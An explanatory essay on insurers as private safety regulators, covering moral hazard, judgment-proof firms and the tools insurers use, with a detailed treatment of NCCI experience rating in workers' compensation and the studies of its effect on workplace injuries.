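# Insurers as private safety regulators of hazardous industries

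## How insurance can raise or lower a firm's spending on safety

Many insurers try to prevent the losses they cover. In dangerous industries they have raised prices for firms with bad accident records, sent engineers to inspect boilers and nuclear power plants, and refused to cover factories that ignored their safety rules. Scholars call this regulation by insurance, because the insurer does work that otherwise falls to government inspectors and courts, but they disagree about how much good it does. Insurance also weakens a firm's own reason to be careful, since somebody else will pay for the accident, and an insurer has to offset this effect before it can make a firm safer. Researchers now ask how much good insurance could do with developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These developers might cause very large accidents, and their industry has no record of past catastrophes from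 which to calculate a price.

### What a policy covers

A firm that buys insurance pays a premium, usually every year, and the insurer promises to pay for losses of a stated kind. Most policies leave some of the loss with the firm. The deductible is what the firm pays before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If an accident costs $10 million and the policy has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $8 million, the insurer pays $8 million and the firm pays $2 million.

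Property insurance pays for damage to the firm's own buildings, machines and stock, while liability insurance pays what the firm owes to other people it has harmed. Someone who might be hurt in an accident has a reason to avoid it whatever the policy pays. When the victims are strangers, the threat of having to compensate them is often the main financial reason for care, and liability insurance covers that compensation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore expects liability insurance to encourage carelessness more than insurance of one's own losses does.

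Nineteenth-century judges worried that firms would take less care if they were shielded from liability. When American railways began to contract out of their duty of care to passengers, a New York judge blamed a rise in accidents on "the decreasing care and vigilance on the part of these corporations" (Abraham 2005, *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*). Abraham adds that liability insurance reached the United States from Britain in the 1880s, at first for employers whose workers might sue them. Opponents argued in court that it would encourage negligence, but the courts allowed it. Shavell (2000) notes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance completely. In the United States, insurers paid about $61 billion of the $65 billion in liability payments made in 1990.

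The judges' worry is now called moral hazard, which means that policyholders have less reason to take care once someone else pays for losses. Trout cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia on car insurance and traffic deaths that found strong evidence of it.

### A $10 million accident

Suppose an accident at a plant would do $10 million of harm to the plant's neighbours. The chance of an accident is 5% a year with no precautions, 3% if the firm spends $100,000 a year on safety, and 2% if it spends $300,000.

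The expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost, so it starts at $500,000 a year. The first $100,000 of spending on precautions cuts it by $200,000, but the next $200,000 cuts it by only another $100,000. Adding the spending to the expected harm gives a total of $500,000 with no precautions, $400,000 with the modest ones and $500,000 again with the expensive ones. Economists call the spending that gives the lowest total the efficient level of care. In symbols, it is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that spending, and *L* is the loss.

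The table shows the firm's yearly cost in different situations. For now, it assumes that the law makes the firm pay for any accident it causes, that the owner considers only average costs, and that premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Spending plus expected harm | Uninsured firm with $2 million | Full cover, flat premium | Full cover, premium follows precautions |
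|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 3% | $400,000 | $160,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| $300,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $340,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |

An uninsured firm with more than $10 million in assets bears the whole loss from an accident, so it faces the totals in the third column and spends $100,000 on safety. An uninsured firm with $2 million in assets can lose only that much, even in a $10 million accident. Cutting the chance of an accident from 5% to 3% is worth $40,000 a year to its owner but costs $100,000, so the firm spends nothing.

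Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In this section's example, spending the $100,000 is worthwhile to the owner only if the firm has at least about $5 million to lose.

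When a judgment-proof firm has an accident, any money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for it. Shavell (2005) notes this effect in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and adds that it matters less the rarer the accident. For the $2 million firm, it lowers the cost of the modest precautions from $160,000 to $157,000, too little to change its decision. The liability rule matters more. If the law made the firm pay only when it had failed to take the $100,000 of precautions, spending the money would free it from liability altogether, and any firm with more than $2 million would spend it.

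If the firm has full cover, with no deductible and a limit of $10 million, and its premium stays the same whatever it does, precautions save it nothing, so it spends nothing on them. This is moral hazard. An insurer that charged $300,000 in the hope of a 3% risk would lose $200,000 a year on average, so it has to charge $500,000. The firm then pays for the higher risk through its premium but still has no reason to reduce it.

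If the insurer can see a firm's precautions and price them, the premium is $500,000 for a firm that takes none, $300,000 for one that spends $100,000, and $200,000 for one that spends $300,000. The firm's cheapest choice is to spend $100,000 on precautions, for a total of $400,000. A wealthy uninsured firm would spend the same amount on precautions, so full cover does not weaken the insured firm's incentive to take them. Whether insurance raises or lowers care depends heavily on how much the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check that a plant has installed a safety device but, as Shavell points out, it is much harder to tell how well an electricity company trains the people who run its reactor.

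An insurer that cannot observe how careful a firm is can make the firm bear part of any loss. With a flat premium and a $6 million deductible, a firm that can pay the deductible saves an average of $120,000 a year by cutting the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%, so it spends the $100,000 required. Shavell shows that buyers may prefer such partial cover because the precautions it prompts lower its price. A deductible would not lead the firm with $2 million to spend the $100,000, because that firm could not pay the deductible.

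### Why the $2 million firm stays uninsured

The judgment-proof firm does not want a policy whose premium depends on its precautions. Full cover would cost it $400,000 a year, $300,000 for the premium and $100,000 for precautions, while going without insurance costs it $100,000 on average. Four-fifths of the premium would cover the $8 million of harm that the firm could not pay on its own, so the benefit would go to its victims.

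Risk aversion makes insurance more attractive, but not enough to justify the price here. If the owner is as risk-averse as Shavell assumes in one illustration, where the value of wealth rises with its square root, the owner would pay about $195,000 a year to remove the risk, which is less than half the price. An equally risk-averse firm would start to buy full cover at around $5.2 million in assets. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) traces policy limits to the same cause. Bankruptcy already caps what a firm can lose, so the firm has little reason to buy cover beyond that cap.

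The $2 million firm will probably buy full cover only if it must. If a government makes insurance a condition of doing business, and insurers can observe precautions, the firm spends $100,000 on safety instead of nothing. The requirement also affects whether the plant runs at all. If the plant earns $250,000 a year before accident costs and the expected harm alone is $500,000, an uninsured owner keeps it open, but an owner who has to pay for full cover closes it.

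Compulsory insurance can also reduce spending on safety. A firm with $6 million would spend the $100,000 if it were uninsured, but not if the law forces it to buy full cover at a flat premium. Shavell concludes that where insurers cannot observe care, requiring firms to hold minimum assets may be better. Either requirement can also keep out a worthwhile business that is short of money. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage strongly support the idea that firms with little to lose take too little care, and that one of them, Boomhower (2019), shows that compulsory insurance can help.

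### The insurer's tools

Whether the firm in the example spends more or less on safety depends on what the insurer does before or after it sells the policy. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) and *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) describe the insurer's main tools, as does a shorter version of *Outsourcing Regulation* written for the Cato Institute.

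Insurers' most basic way to influence a firm's spending on safety is through price. They ask applicants detailed questions, pool their data through shared bureaus, and adjust the premium based on what they learn about a firm's precautions or, in experience rating, on its past losses. A discount also shows a firm how much the insurer thinks a precaution is worth. The firm has good reason to believe that figure, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer under monitoring. However, an insurer can monitor a car much more easily than a chemical plant.

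An insurer can also make precautions a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm ignored them. Shavell shows that this can work as well as pricing, even if the insurer finds out only after the accident, provided the firm has enough assets to lose. Suppose an insurer charges a $300,000 premium and the firm promises to spend $100,000 on precautions. A firm with $20 million will take the precautions, because skipping them means a 5% chance of paying $10 million without insurance. A firm with $2 million has only $1.7 million left to lose after paying the premium. Skipping the precautions saves it $100,000 and costs it $85,000 on average, so it skips them, and if the accident happens, most of the harm goes uncompensated.

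The insurer of a judgment-proof firm has a strong reason to inspect the firm before an accident happens. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to check how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. If the engineers find problems, the insurer can refuse to sell the policy. Refusal is a weak threat to a firm that would rather go uninsured, but it can close a business that the law or a lender requires to be insured.

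Inspectors often give advice as well. Insurers of manufacturers review product designs and warnings, and insurers of employers suggest how to rearrange a workplace or train its staff. Many consultants do the same, but Baker and Swedloff point out that an insurer, unlike a consultant, pays if a covered loss occurs, whether its advice was good or bad. Some insurers also fund research. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings, and home insurers have financed a laboratory that tests building methods against wind, fire and hail. Insurers call this kind of inspection, advice and research "loss control".

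Insurers also lobby for public rules, as American car insurers did for compulsory airbags. A legal requirement applies even to firms and drivers whom no single insurer could persuade, and the government, rather than the insurer, checks compliance.

### Why an insurer would want fewer accidents

An insurer lives on risk. Nobody would buy its policies if accidents stopped, so its interest in preventing them needs some explaining.

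An insurer can gain by paying for a plant's precautions partly because the premium is fixed until renewal, so the insurer keeps whatever it saves on claims before then. Suppose it charges the plant $500,000 to cover a 5% risk of a $10 million loss. If $100,000 of precautions then cut the risk to 3%, the insurer's expected claims fall by $200,000, so it comes out ahead even if it pays for the precautions itself.

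When the policy comes up for renewal, a rival insurer can offer the same cover for $350,000 on condition that the firm spends $100,000 on safety. The firm then pays $450,000 in total instead of $500,000, and the rival expects to make $50,000. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that cheaper cover brings in customers who could not afford it before.

The conflict between an insurer's owners and its policyholders hardly arises in a mutual insurer, because the policyholders are the owners. They pay the premiums and share the profits and losses, so they gain from any safety measure that costs less than the losses it prevents.

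These reasons for a single insurer to want safer customers do not show that insurers as a group want a safer world. If every plant cut its risk from 5% to 3%, fair premiums would fall by two-fifths across the industry. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit from preserving risks, for example by lobbying against technologies such as driverless cars that threaten their business. They also argue that when insurers pay ransoms to hackers, they finance further attacks, which raises demand for insurance. Trout notes that other scholars dispute the charge that insurers increase risk on purpose, and also notes that insurers already put most of their efforts into reducing it.

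### The regulation thesis

The regulation thesis is the claim that insurers often act much like regulators, reducing harm below what it would be without insurance. Its supporters, including Ben-Shahar and Logue, argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and, unlike agencies, lose money when they misjudge it.

The dispute is over what Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls the net regulatory effect, which is the reduction in harm from the insurer's safety efforts minus the increase from moral hazard. This effect depends on what the firm would have done uninsured. Compulsory, well-priced cover lowers the risk at the firm with $2 million from 5% to 3%, which reduces expected harm by $200,000 a year. The same policy makes no difference at the firm with $20 million, which would have been at 3% anyway, and a flat premium would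 raise that firm's risk to 5%. Insurance can improve safety only if something is already keeping care too low, such as a lack of assets, overconfidence, or ignorance of what precautions would achieve.

Skeptics, led by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think most of what insurers do resembles the case of the $20 million firm. In their view, inspections and discounts mainly limit the carelessness that the policy itself would otherwise cause, and insurers face serious obstacles to doing more.

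## How experience rating puts a price on accidents

An insurer that cannot see how carefully a firm works can still count its accidents. American insurers use accident records to set premiums for workers' compensation, which pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of employees hurt at work, regardless of fault. Nearly every state requires employers to carry this insurance. In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) collects claims data from insurers and calculates a number from each employer's record. Any insurer that covers the employer multiplies the premium by that number.

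### From payroll to premium

The premium starts with the payroll. Each kind of work has a rate per $100 of wages, which reflects the average cost of injuries among all employers for that kind of work. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company that pays its office staff $70,000 a year, at a rate of $0.75, and its roofers $200,000, at a rate of $63.17. The office staff add $525 to the premium and the roofers add $126,340, for a total of $126,865.

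That total is the standard premium, the price for a firm with an average record. If insurers made no further adjustment, careful roofing companies would pay as much per $100 of wages as reckless ones, and insurers would have a reason to accept only the careful ones. NCCI therefore compares each firm's losses with the average for its class and calculates an experience modification factor. With a factor of 1.25, the roofing company pays $158,581.

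A firm cannot get rid of a bad factor by changing insurers. The rules in O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues (2024), *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*, forbid insurers to cancel or rewrite a policy to avoid the factor. If the business changes hands, its record generally passes to the new owner.

### The formula

NCCI takes the firm's claims from three policy years and divides each claim at a dollar amount called the split point. Missouri's split point for 2026 is $22,500, according to Mattei, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Missouri Advisory Loss Costs and Rating Values Filing*, so a $50,000 claim there has $22,500 below the split point and $27,500 above it. North Carolina has used $25,500 since April 2025, according to NCRB's *Overview and Instructions for Experience Modification Calculation*. The factor, *M*, is then

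*M* = [*Ap* + *W*·*Ae* + (1 − *W*)·*Ee* + *B*] / (*E* + *B*)

*A* is the firm's actual losses, and *E* is its expected losses, meaning those of an average firm with the same payroll in the same classes. The letter *p* marks primary losses, the part below the split point, and *e* marks excess losses, the part above it, so *E* is the sum of *Ep* and *Ee*. *W* is a weight between 0 and 1, and *B* is an amount of money. Both depend on the firm's expected losses, and NCCI publishes tables of them for each state.

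*Ap*, the losses below the split point, counts in full because the number of injuries predicts future claims better than their cost does. NCCI compares the death of a worker in their twenties, who leaves a spouse and three children, with the death of one in their fifties with no dependants. The first costs the insurer much more, although the two accidents may have been identical. The weight *W* reduces the losses above the split point for the same reason. Washington State, which runs its own scheme, also discounts the upper part of large claims. Its rule, *WAC 296-17-855*, cites actuarial studies that found this part less useful for prediction.

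The term (1 − *W*)·*Ee* replaces the discounted part with the average firm's figure. Without it, a firm with average losses would get a factor below 1. *B* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and pulls *M* towards 1, so a single bad year doesn't move the premium too far. NCCI also ignores the part of any claim above a cap, which is $168,000 in Missouri.

NCCI chooses these values mainly to predict claims. Evans (2021), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the … Experience Rating Plan*, describes the main test. Actuaries sort firms by their factors into five groups of equal size and check whether later claims make up the same share of the adjusted premium in each group. If the share is higher for firms with high factors, the factors are too close to 1. A review that led to changes in 2012 found that they were slightly too close, because the split point had stayed at $5,000 while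 the average claim had more than doubled. Over three years, NCCI raised the split point to $15,000 plus inflation. It later replaced a nationwide split point, which Gallagher, an insurance broker, puts at $18,500, with a separate one for each state.

### A worked example

Suppose the average firm of a certain size and type has $100,000 of losses in three years, $40,000 below the split point and $60,000 above it. The standard premium is $55,000 a year, *W* is 0.10 and *B* is $20,000. One such firm has had five injuries that cost $7,500 each and one that cost $122,500. With a split point of $22,500, it has $60,000 of losses below the split point and $100,000 above it, so

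*M* = ($60,000 + $10,000 + $54,000 + $20,000) / $120,000 = 1.20

The firm pays a surcharge of 20%, or $11,000 a year. Another way to write the formula shows where the surcharge comes from:

*M* = 1 + [(*Ap* − *Ep*) + *W*·(*Ae* − *Ee*)] / (*E* + *B*)

The firm exceeded the average by $20,000 below the split point and by $40,000 above it, but the $40,000 counts as only $4,000.

One more injury, costing $10,000, would have raised the firm's factor by 0.083 and its annual premium by $4,583. An injury normally stays in the calculation for three years, so the firm would pay about $13,750 in total, which is more than the insurer paid out. If the worst injury had cost $10,000 more, only $1,000 of that would count, and the firm would pay about $1,375 more over three years. NCCI rounds factors to two decimal places, so real bills would differ a little.

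This example uses round numbers for *W* and *B*. Missouri's 2026 tables set *W* at 0.13 and *B* at $64,170 for a firm of this size, which lowers the factor to 1.15. The extra $10,000 would then cost the firm about $10,100 if it fell below the split point and about $1,300 if it fell above.

A firm has a reason to hide small claims when each dollar of them adds more than a dollar to its premiums. In the example, reporting a $1,000 doctor's bill would add $1,375 to the firm's later premiums, so the firm would save money by paying the doctor itself and not reporting the bill. NCCI counts only 30% of a claim that involves medical bills but no payments for lost wages, which cuts the cost of reporting the bill to about $410. Evans says the discount exists because firms are tempted to hide small claims.

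### Many small injuries or one grave one

Suppose instead that an accident paralyses one of the firm's workers and costs the insurer $1 million. Missouri's cap limits the amount that enters the calculation to $168,000, of which $22,500 counts at full value and the other $145,500 at a tenth. The accident costs the firm about $51,000 in higher premiums over three years. Five injuries of $7,500 each, which cost the insurer $37,500 altogether, would cost the firm slightly more.

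The cap also applies to accidents with several victims. NCRB counts an accident that injures two or more people at no more than twice the limit for one claim, and it also doubles the maximum below the split point. With Missouri's dollar amounts, an explosion that killed two or more workers would cost the firm in the example at most about $102,000 in premiums, regardless of how many died.

Two precautions that each save the insurer an average of $10,000 a year can save the firm very different amounts in premiums. For example, one might prevent a $10,000 injury every year, while the other removes a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million injury. For each year of use, the first would save the firm $13,750 in later premiums, and the second would save it about $510 on average. If each cost $5,000 a year, a firm that looked only at its premium would pay for the first but not the second.

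Actuaries defend this on the grounds that small injuries are a warning of large ones. NCCI points out that any of ten minor accidents could have been a very expensive one in other circumstances. This is persuasive for falls and unguarded machines, where the same hazard can bruise one worker and kill another, so a firm that prevents the small injuries will also prevent some of the serious ones. It is much less persuasive for a chemical plant where a tank might explode once in fifty years, because the plant can have very few cuts and sprains, and a low factor, until the tank explodes.

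Recent changes have shifted the incentive further towards preventing small injuries. SAIF's *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?* describes NCCI's plan to lower the cap in every state, on the ground that outlying claims predict little. In April 2024 North Carolina's cap fell from $305,500 to $179,000, while its split point rose from $18,500 to $25,000. At a weight of 0.10, the counted amount for a $1 million injury would have fallen from $47,200 to $40,400, while the amount for a $25,000 injury would have risen from $19,150 to $25,000.

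### Why small firms feel it less

A small firm's claims record depends mostly on luck. The firm may go for years without a claim and then have one that costs many times its annual premium, so its record is a poor guide to how safe it is. Actuaries use the term "credibility" for the weight they give a firm's own record relative to the average for its class, and a small firm's record has little credibility.

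The smallest firms are not experience rated. Since July 2026, a Missouri firm has needed $10,000 of premium over two years, or an average of $5,000 a year over a longer period, to qualify. Below that threshold, its factor stays at 1.00 however many accidents it has, so taking precautions doesn't lower its premium. California's rating bureau, WCIRB (2023), reports that claim frequency fell 17% more at newly rated firms than at similar unrated ones.

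The table applies Missouri's 2026 values to firms of different sizes. As in the worked example, 40% of expected losses fall below the split point, and a year's standard premium equals 55% of three years' expected losses. The cost columns show how much another $10,000 in claims adds to a firm's premiums over three years.

| Expected losses over three years | *W* | *B* | Cost of $10,000 below the split point | Cost of $10,000 above it | Factor with no claims |
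|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.16 | $64,170 | $2,200 | $400 | 0.93 |
| $100,000 | 0.13 | $64,170 | $10,100 | $1,300 | 0.71 |
| $1 million | 0.38 | $99,045 | $15,000 | $5,700 | 0.43 |
| $10 million | 0.77 | $601,245 | $15,600 | $12,000 | 0.19 |

The smallest firm in the table pays $5,500 a year, and a perfect record saves it less than $400. The cost of a bad record is also limited. An injury of $122,500 would give the firm a factor of 1.45, but O'Brien and colleagues set a maximum of 1.10 + 0.0004·*E*/*G*, where *G* is the state's average claim in thousands of dollars. In Missouri this limits the firm's factor to 1.39, a surcharge of about $2,100 a year. For the firm with $100,000 of expected losses, the maximum is almost 4, so it rarely applies.

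The largest firm in the table pays for most of its claims through its factor, including most of the amount between the split point and the cap. *W* rises with firm size but stops at 0.88. The cap still limits what this firm pays for its worst accidents, so a $1 million injury would cost it about $209,000 in premiums. SAIF notes that NCCI's latest revision, taken by itself, gives large firms more credibility and small firms less. New York varies the split point with the firm's expected losses, according to NYCIRB, the state's rating board.

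### The wait for a lower premium

For the three years in the formula, NCCI uses policies that began between 21 and 57 months before the new factor takes effect and leaves out more recent ones. Insurers do not have to report on a policy until 18 months after it starts, which gives them time to work out what its injuries will cost.

If a firm renews its policy every January, its 2026 factor depends on its claims from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Machine guards installed in January 2026 would not affect its premium until January 2028, when its 2026 claims first count, alongside those from 2024 and 2025. The firm gets the full reduction only in 2030, when all three years of claims date from after the installation.

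The delay makes the reward worth less. An extra $10,000 injury in mid-2026 costs the firm in the worked example $4,583 in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, or $13,750 in total. If the firm could earn 10% a year on its money, those payments would be equivalent to about $10,900 at the time of the injury. An owner who expects to close the business before 2028 can ignore them.

A firm can get a quicker return by reducing the cost of injuries that have already happened. Insurers report on each policy again in later years, and NCCI uses the latest figures, so bringing an injured employee back to work sooner can lower the firm's next factor. NCCI counts getting employees back to work sooner among the purposes of experience rating, though it does not make the workplace safer.

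### Retrospective rating, large deductibles and self-insurance

Large employers can choose arrangements that charge them more directly for their accidents. Under retrospective rating, the insurer recalculates a year's premium after the year ends, using that year's claims. The firm pays a fixed charge, the cost of its claims, and an added amount for handling them, subject to a minimum and maximum premium.

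Suppose the insurer charges a fixed $150,000 plus 1.1 times the year's claims, up to a maximum premium of $800,000. In a year with $300,000 of claims, the firm pays $480,000. A further injury costing $10,000 adds $11,000 to the premium, and the firm does not have to wait two years to see the increase. A further injury costing $1 million adds only $320,000, because the premium reaches the maximum.

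Firms can also pay the insurer a set charge to exclude the part of each accident's cost above a chosen limit from the calculation. Mattei and colleagues list the charges for Missouri, where a limit of $100,000 per accident carries a charge of 21.5% of the expected cost of claims and claims handling in the least hazardous group of occupations and 47.1% in the most hazardous. Firms with the most dangerous work can therefore shift nearly half of this expected cost back to the insurer at a price fixed in advance.

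With a large deductible, the insurer pays the injured worker and then bills the firm for costs up to a limit, say $250,000 per accident. The firm therefore pays for an injury almost at once, and it pays small claims in full. In most states the claims also count towards its experience modification factor. Evans reports that a few states count only what remains after the deductible, which makes firms with deductibles look safer than they are and shifts some of their costs to other employers. Regulators there accept this because they expect deductibles to encourage safety.

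A self-insured firm pays its workers' claims from its own funds. States generally allow this only for firms that can show they have the money, and many such firms buy a policy for losses above a high threshold. Insurers that sell policies with large deductibles usually ask for collateral, since they must pay the worker even if the firm goes bankrupt.

A firm with a $250,000 deductible pays five times as much for the paralysed worker's $1 million injury as the firm in the worked example pays through its factor, but the insurer still bears three-quarters of the loss. A self-insured firm with no cover above a threshold bears all of it, up to the value of its assets.

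## What studies of workers' compensation found

An employer can lower its experience modification factor by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging claims, contesting them, or hurrying injured workers back to work. Economists have studied the effect of experience rating since the 1970s, mostly using claims records, in which a prevented injury and an unreported one look the same.

Fair comparisons are hard to find because American insurers apply experience rating to every employer above a modest size. Researchers have therefore compared large firms with small ones, followed Canadian firms through rule changes, and studied Californian firms on either side of the size threshold.

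### What happens when benefits rise

Higher benefits for injured workers give workers more reason to claim for an injury, and perhaps less reason to avoid one, but they also give employers whose premiums depend on claims more reason to prevent injuries. Large firms pay a larger share of the cost of their own claims than small firms do, so higher benefits should raise injury rates less at large firms. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, tested this prediction with data from 25 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1979. The data supported it for all injuries taken together, but less strongly for injuries that kept people off work.

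Ruser used firm size as a proxy for experience rating, but large firms differ from small ones in other ways. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006) point out in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* that safety may cost large firms less per worker, and that workers at large firms more often belong to unions and know their rights. These workers may already claim for most of their injuries, in which case higher benefits would add few claims even without experience rating.

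Kniesner and Leeth (1991), in *Improving Workplace Safety*, report that a 10% rise in workers' compensation benefits typically goes with about 4% more reported injuries, but that one study found it goes with 4% fewer deaths. Fortin and Lanoie (1998), in *Effects of Workers' Compensation*, put the increase in injury claims at 4% to 10%. Kniesner and Leeth think most of the increase comes from more reporting rather than more injuries, and note that claims for sprains and back pain jump on Monday mornings. They also report that when benefits go up, small firms show the largest rise in injuries and the smallest fall in deaths, as one would expect if experience rating is what makes employers respond.

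Moore and Viscusi published the largest estimate in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a 1982 survey of incomes with new federal data on workplace deaths. From the relationship between benefits and death rates, they calculated that deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. They concluded that higher premiums make employers careful enough to offset any carelessness that the benefits cause.

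The 20% estimate extrapolates from differences in benefits to a country with no benefits. It also measures the effect of the whole system, including the employer's legal duty to compensate injured workers, not just the effect of insurance. An uninsured firm with the same duty and enough money to meet it would have at least as strong a reason to prevent deaths. The estimate is therefore good evidence that employers respond to the cost of injuries, but not that insurers reduce deaths more than liability alone would.

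### Before and after in Canada

Public boards run workers' compensation in Canada's provinces, and researchers can compare injuries before and after a board changes its rules. *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation* (Bruce and Atkins, 1993) examined death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries before and after the move from flat premiums to experience rating. Bruce and Atkins had predicted that firms would devote more resources to safety, and they describe the evidence as strong confirmation. But they used figures for whole industries, so they could not see whether the firms with the most to gain improved the most. Other changes at the time, such as safer machinery, could also have lowered the death rate.

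Campolieti and colleagues had records for individual firms. In 1986 British Columbia began to extend experience rating from a few industries, such as logging and construction, to nearly all employers. The new plan could raise or lower a firm's rate by up to a third, so a firm in a class that paid $3 per $100 of payroll might pay from $2 to $4. The researchers followed 4,293 newly rated firms from 1983 to 1992. The table gives their preferred estimates, with costs in Canadian dollars.

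| Type of claim | Claims per 1,000 workers a year | Average cost | Change after experience rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | – | No detectable change |
| All claims | 126.2 | $1,381 | −8.1% |

The 8.1% fall amounts to about 11 fewer claims a year per 1,000 workers, nearly all of them cheap. Long-term disability claims rose by only about one per 3,000 workers, but each costs far more. At the average costs in the table, the fall in cheap claims saved about $11,000 a year per 1,000 workers, and the rise in long-term disability claims added nearly as much. Campolieti and colleagues likewise found no significant change in total claim costs per 1,000 workers.

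The plan gave firms little reason to prevent long-term disabilities. It counted only costs paid within a 30-month review period, and the board assessed less than half the cost of long-term disability in the first three years after an injury. A pension awarded after the review period did not affect the firm's premium, so an employer could gain by using appeals to delay the award. The researchers suspect that firms disputed serious claims and hid some minor ones. These practices could account for the fall in minor claims, but they do not fully explain why long-term claims rose by a third.

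Almost all the firms joined the plan in 1987, which left no similar group of unrated firms for comparison. The researchers adjusted for wages, benefits, payroll and unemployment, but other changes in the late 1980s could still explain part of the 8% fall. After the initial drop, claims rose back to their old level before falling again. A separate analysis of individual firms gave a larger fall of 21%. The researchers trust this result less because they had to estimate each firm's workforce from average wages in its industry.

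A larger sample came from Ontario, which strengthened experience rating in 2004. After the year ended, its scheme paid refunds to firms with low claim costs and billed those with high ones. In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) studied 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found that all seven outcomes they measured fell after the change, including total claims, days on benefits, permanent impairments and sudden injuries.

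These falls were in line with long-term trends, and the change applied to every firm at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Tompa and colleagues also found that in certain periods experience rating was linked to some kinds of claim but not others, which they took as a sign that firms may concentrate on managing claims and costs.

Before the paper was published, Tompa had put this more strongly in Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* At that stage, the study had found a shift from claims with lost working time to claims without it, but no significant change in the total. Tompa concluded that experience rating influenced what employers did after an injury more than whether the injury happened. The published paper reports a fall in total claims, so the evidence that experience rating prevents injuries is somewhat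 better than it first appeared.

### California's newly rated firms

Only some Californian firms become experience rated in any given year, so researchers have a comparison group that the Canadian studies lacked. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the full report behind the California rating bureau's 17% figure, compared 5,309 firms that had just passed the size threshold with 2,644 that remained just below it. The 17% was the extra fall in claims at the newly rated firms in the first year. For claims with lost working time, the extra fall was 36%.

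Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which WCIRB's announcement did not mention. Small firms have so few claims that chance can easily produce large percentage differences. Over four years, 56% of the newly rated firms and 72% of the unrated ones had no claims at all.

In *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) analysed about 380,000 observations of Californian employers near the threshold for experience rating. Their preliminary results show claims and costs falling by 8% to 16% once an employer becomes rated. These employers had a strong incentive to reduce claims, since a single $3,700 claim could add $12,000 to their premiums over three years.

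Neuhauser and colleagues also checked whether insurers would reward safe small firms when not required to. After a $10,000 claim, insurers charged an employer without an experience rating only about 0.5% more than if it had had no claim, compared with about 15.6% more for an experience-rated employer. For firms of this size, the incentive therefore came almost entirely from the state's rules rather than from competition between insurers.

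Zhang and colleagues obtained firmer results from employers that were already rated. They compared 14,757 firms whose factor had risen from below 1 to above 1 with about 226,000 firms without such a rise. Among the firms with a rise, the average increase was 0.34, which adds roughly a third of the standard premium to a firm's bill.

A firm whose factor jumps has usually just had an unlucky year, and its claims tend to fall afterwards whatever the firm does, an effect called regression to the mean. Claims at these firms dropped from about 200 to 121 per $100 million of payroll in a single year, before the new factor took effect. The researchers started measuring after this drop to avoid attributing it to experience rating.

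Claim frequency then fell by an extra 3% in the first year and 8% by the third, compared with other rated firms of similar size and industry. Claims involving lost working time fell by an extra 11% by the third year. Firms with annual payrolls between $360,000 and $880,000 responded most. Their claims fell by an extra 8% on average, compared with 5% for larger firms and 2% for smaller ones. The researchers suggest that small firms can't afford much safety equipment, and that many large ones already pay for their injuries through large deductibles.

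Some of this improvement may have other causes. For example, a firm that hires many inexperienced workers could have more injuries for several years, then fewer as those workers learn. The comparison group also included firms whose factor had just fallen below 1. If those firms relaxed their safety efforts, the others would look better by comparison.

A high factor has penalties besides higher premiums. In construction, some customers refuse bids from contractors whose factor is too high. A factor of 1.25 or more can also bring a visit from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. Claims in construction fell by an extra 15% by the third year, and part of that effect may come from how customers and the government use the factor.

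### Whether fewer claims mean fewer injuries

Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence from six studies that injuries become less frequent when experience rating is introduced, and from seven studies that stronger experience rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries. Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012) are more critical in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*. They object that many researchers drew large conclusions from stand-in measures and overly simple ideas about how people behave.

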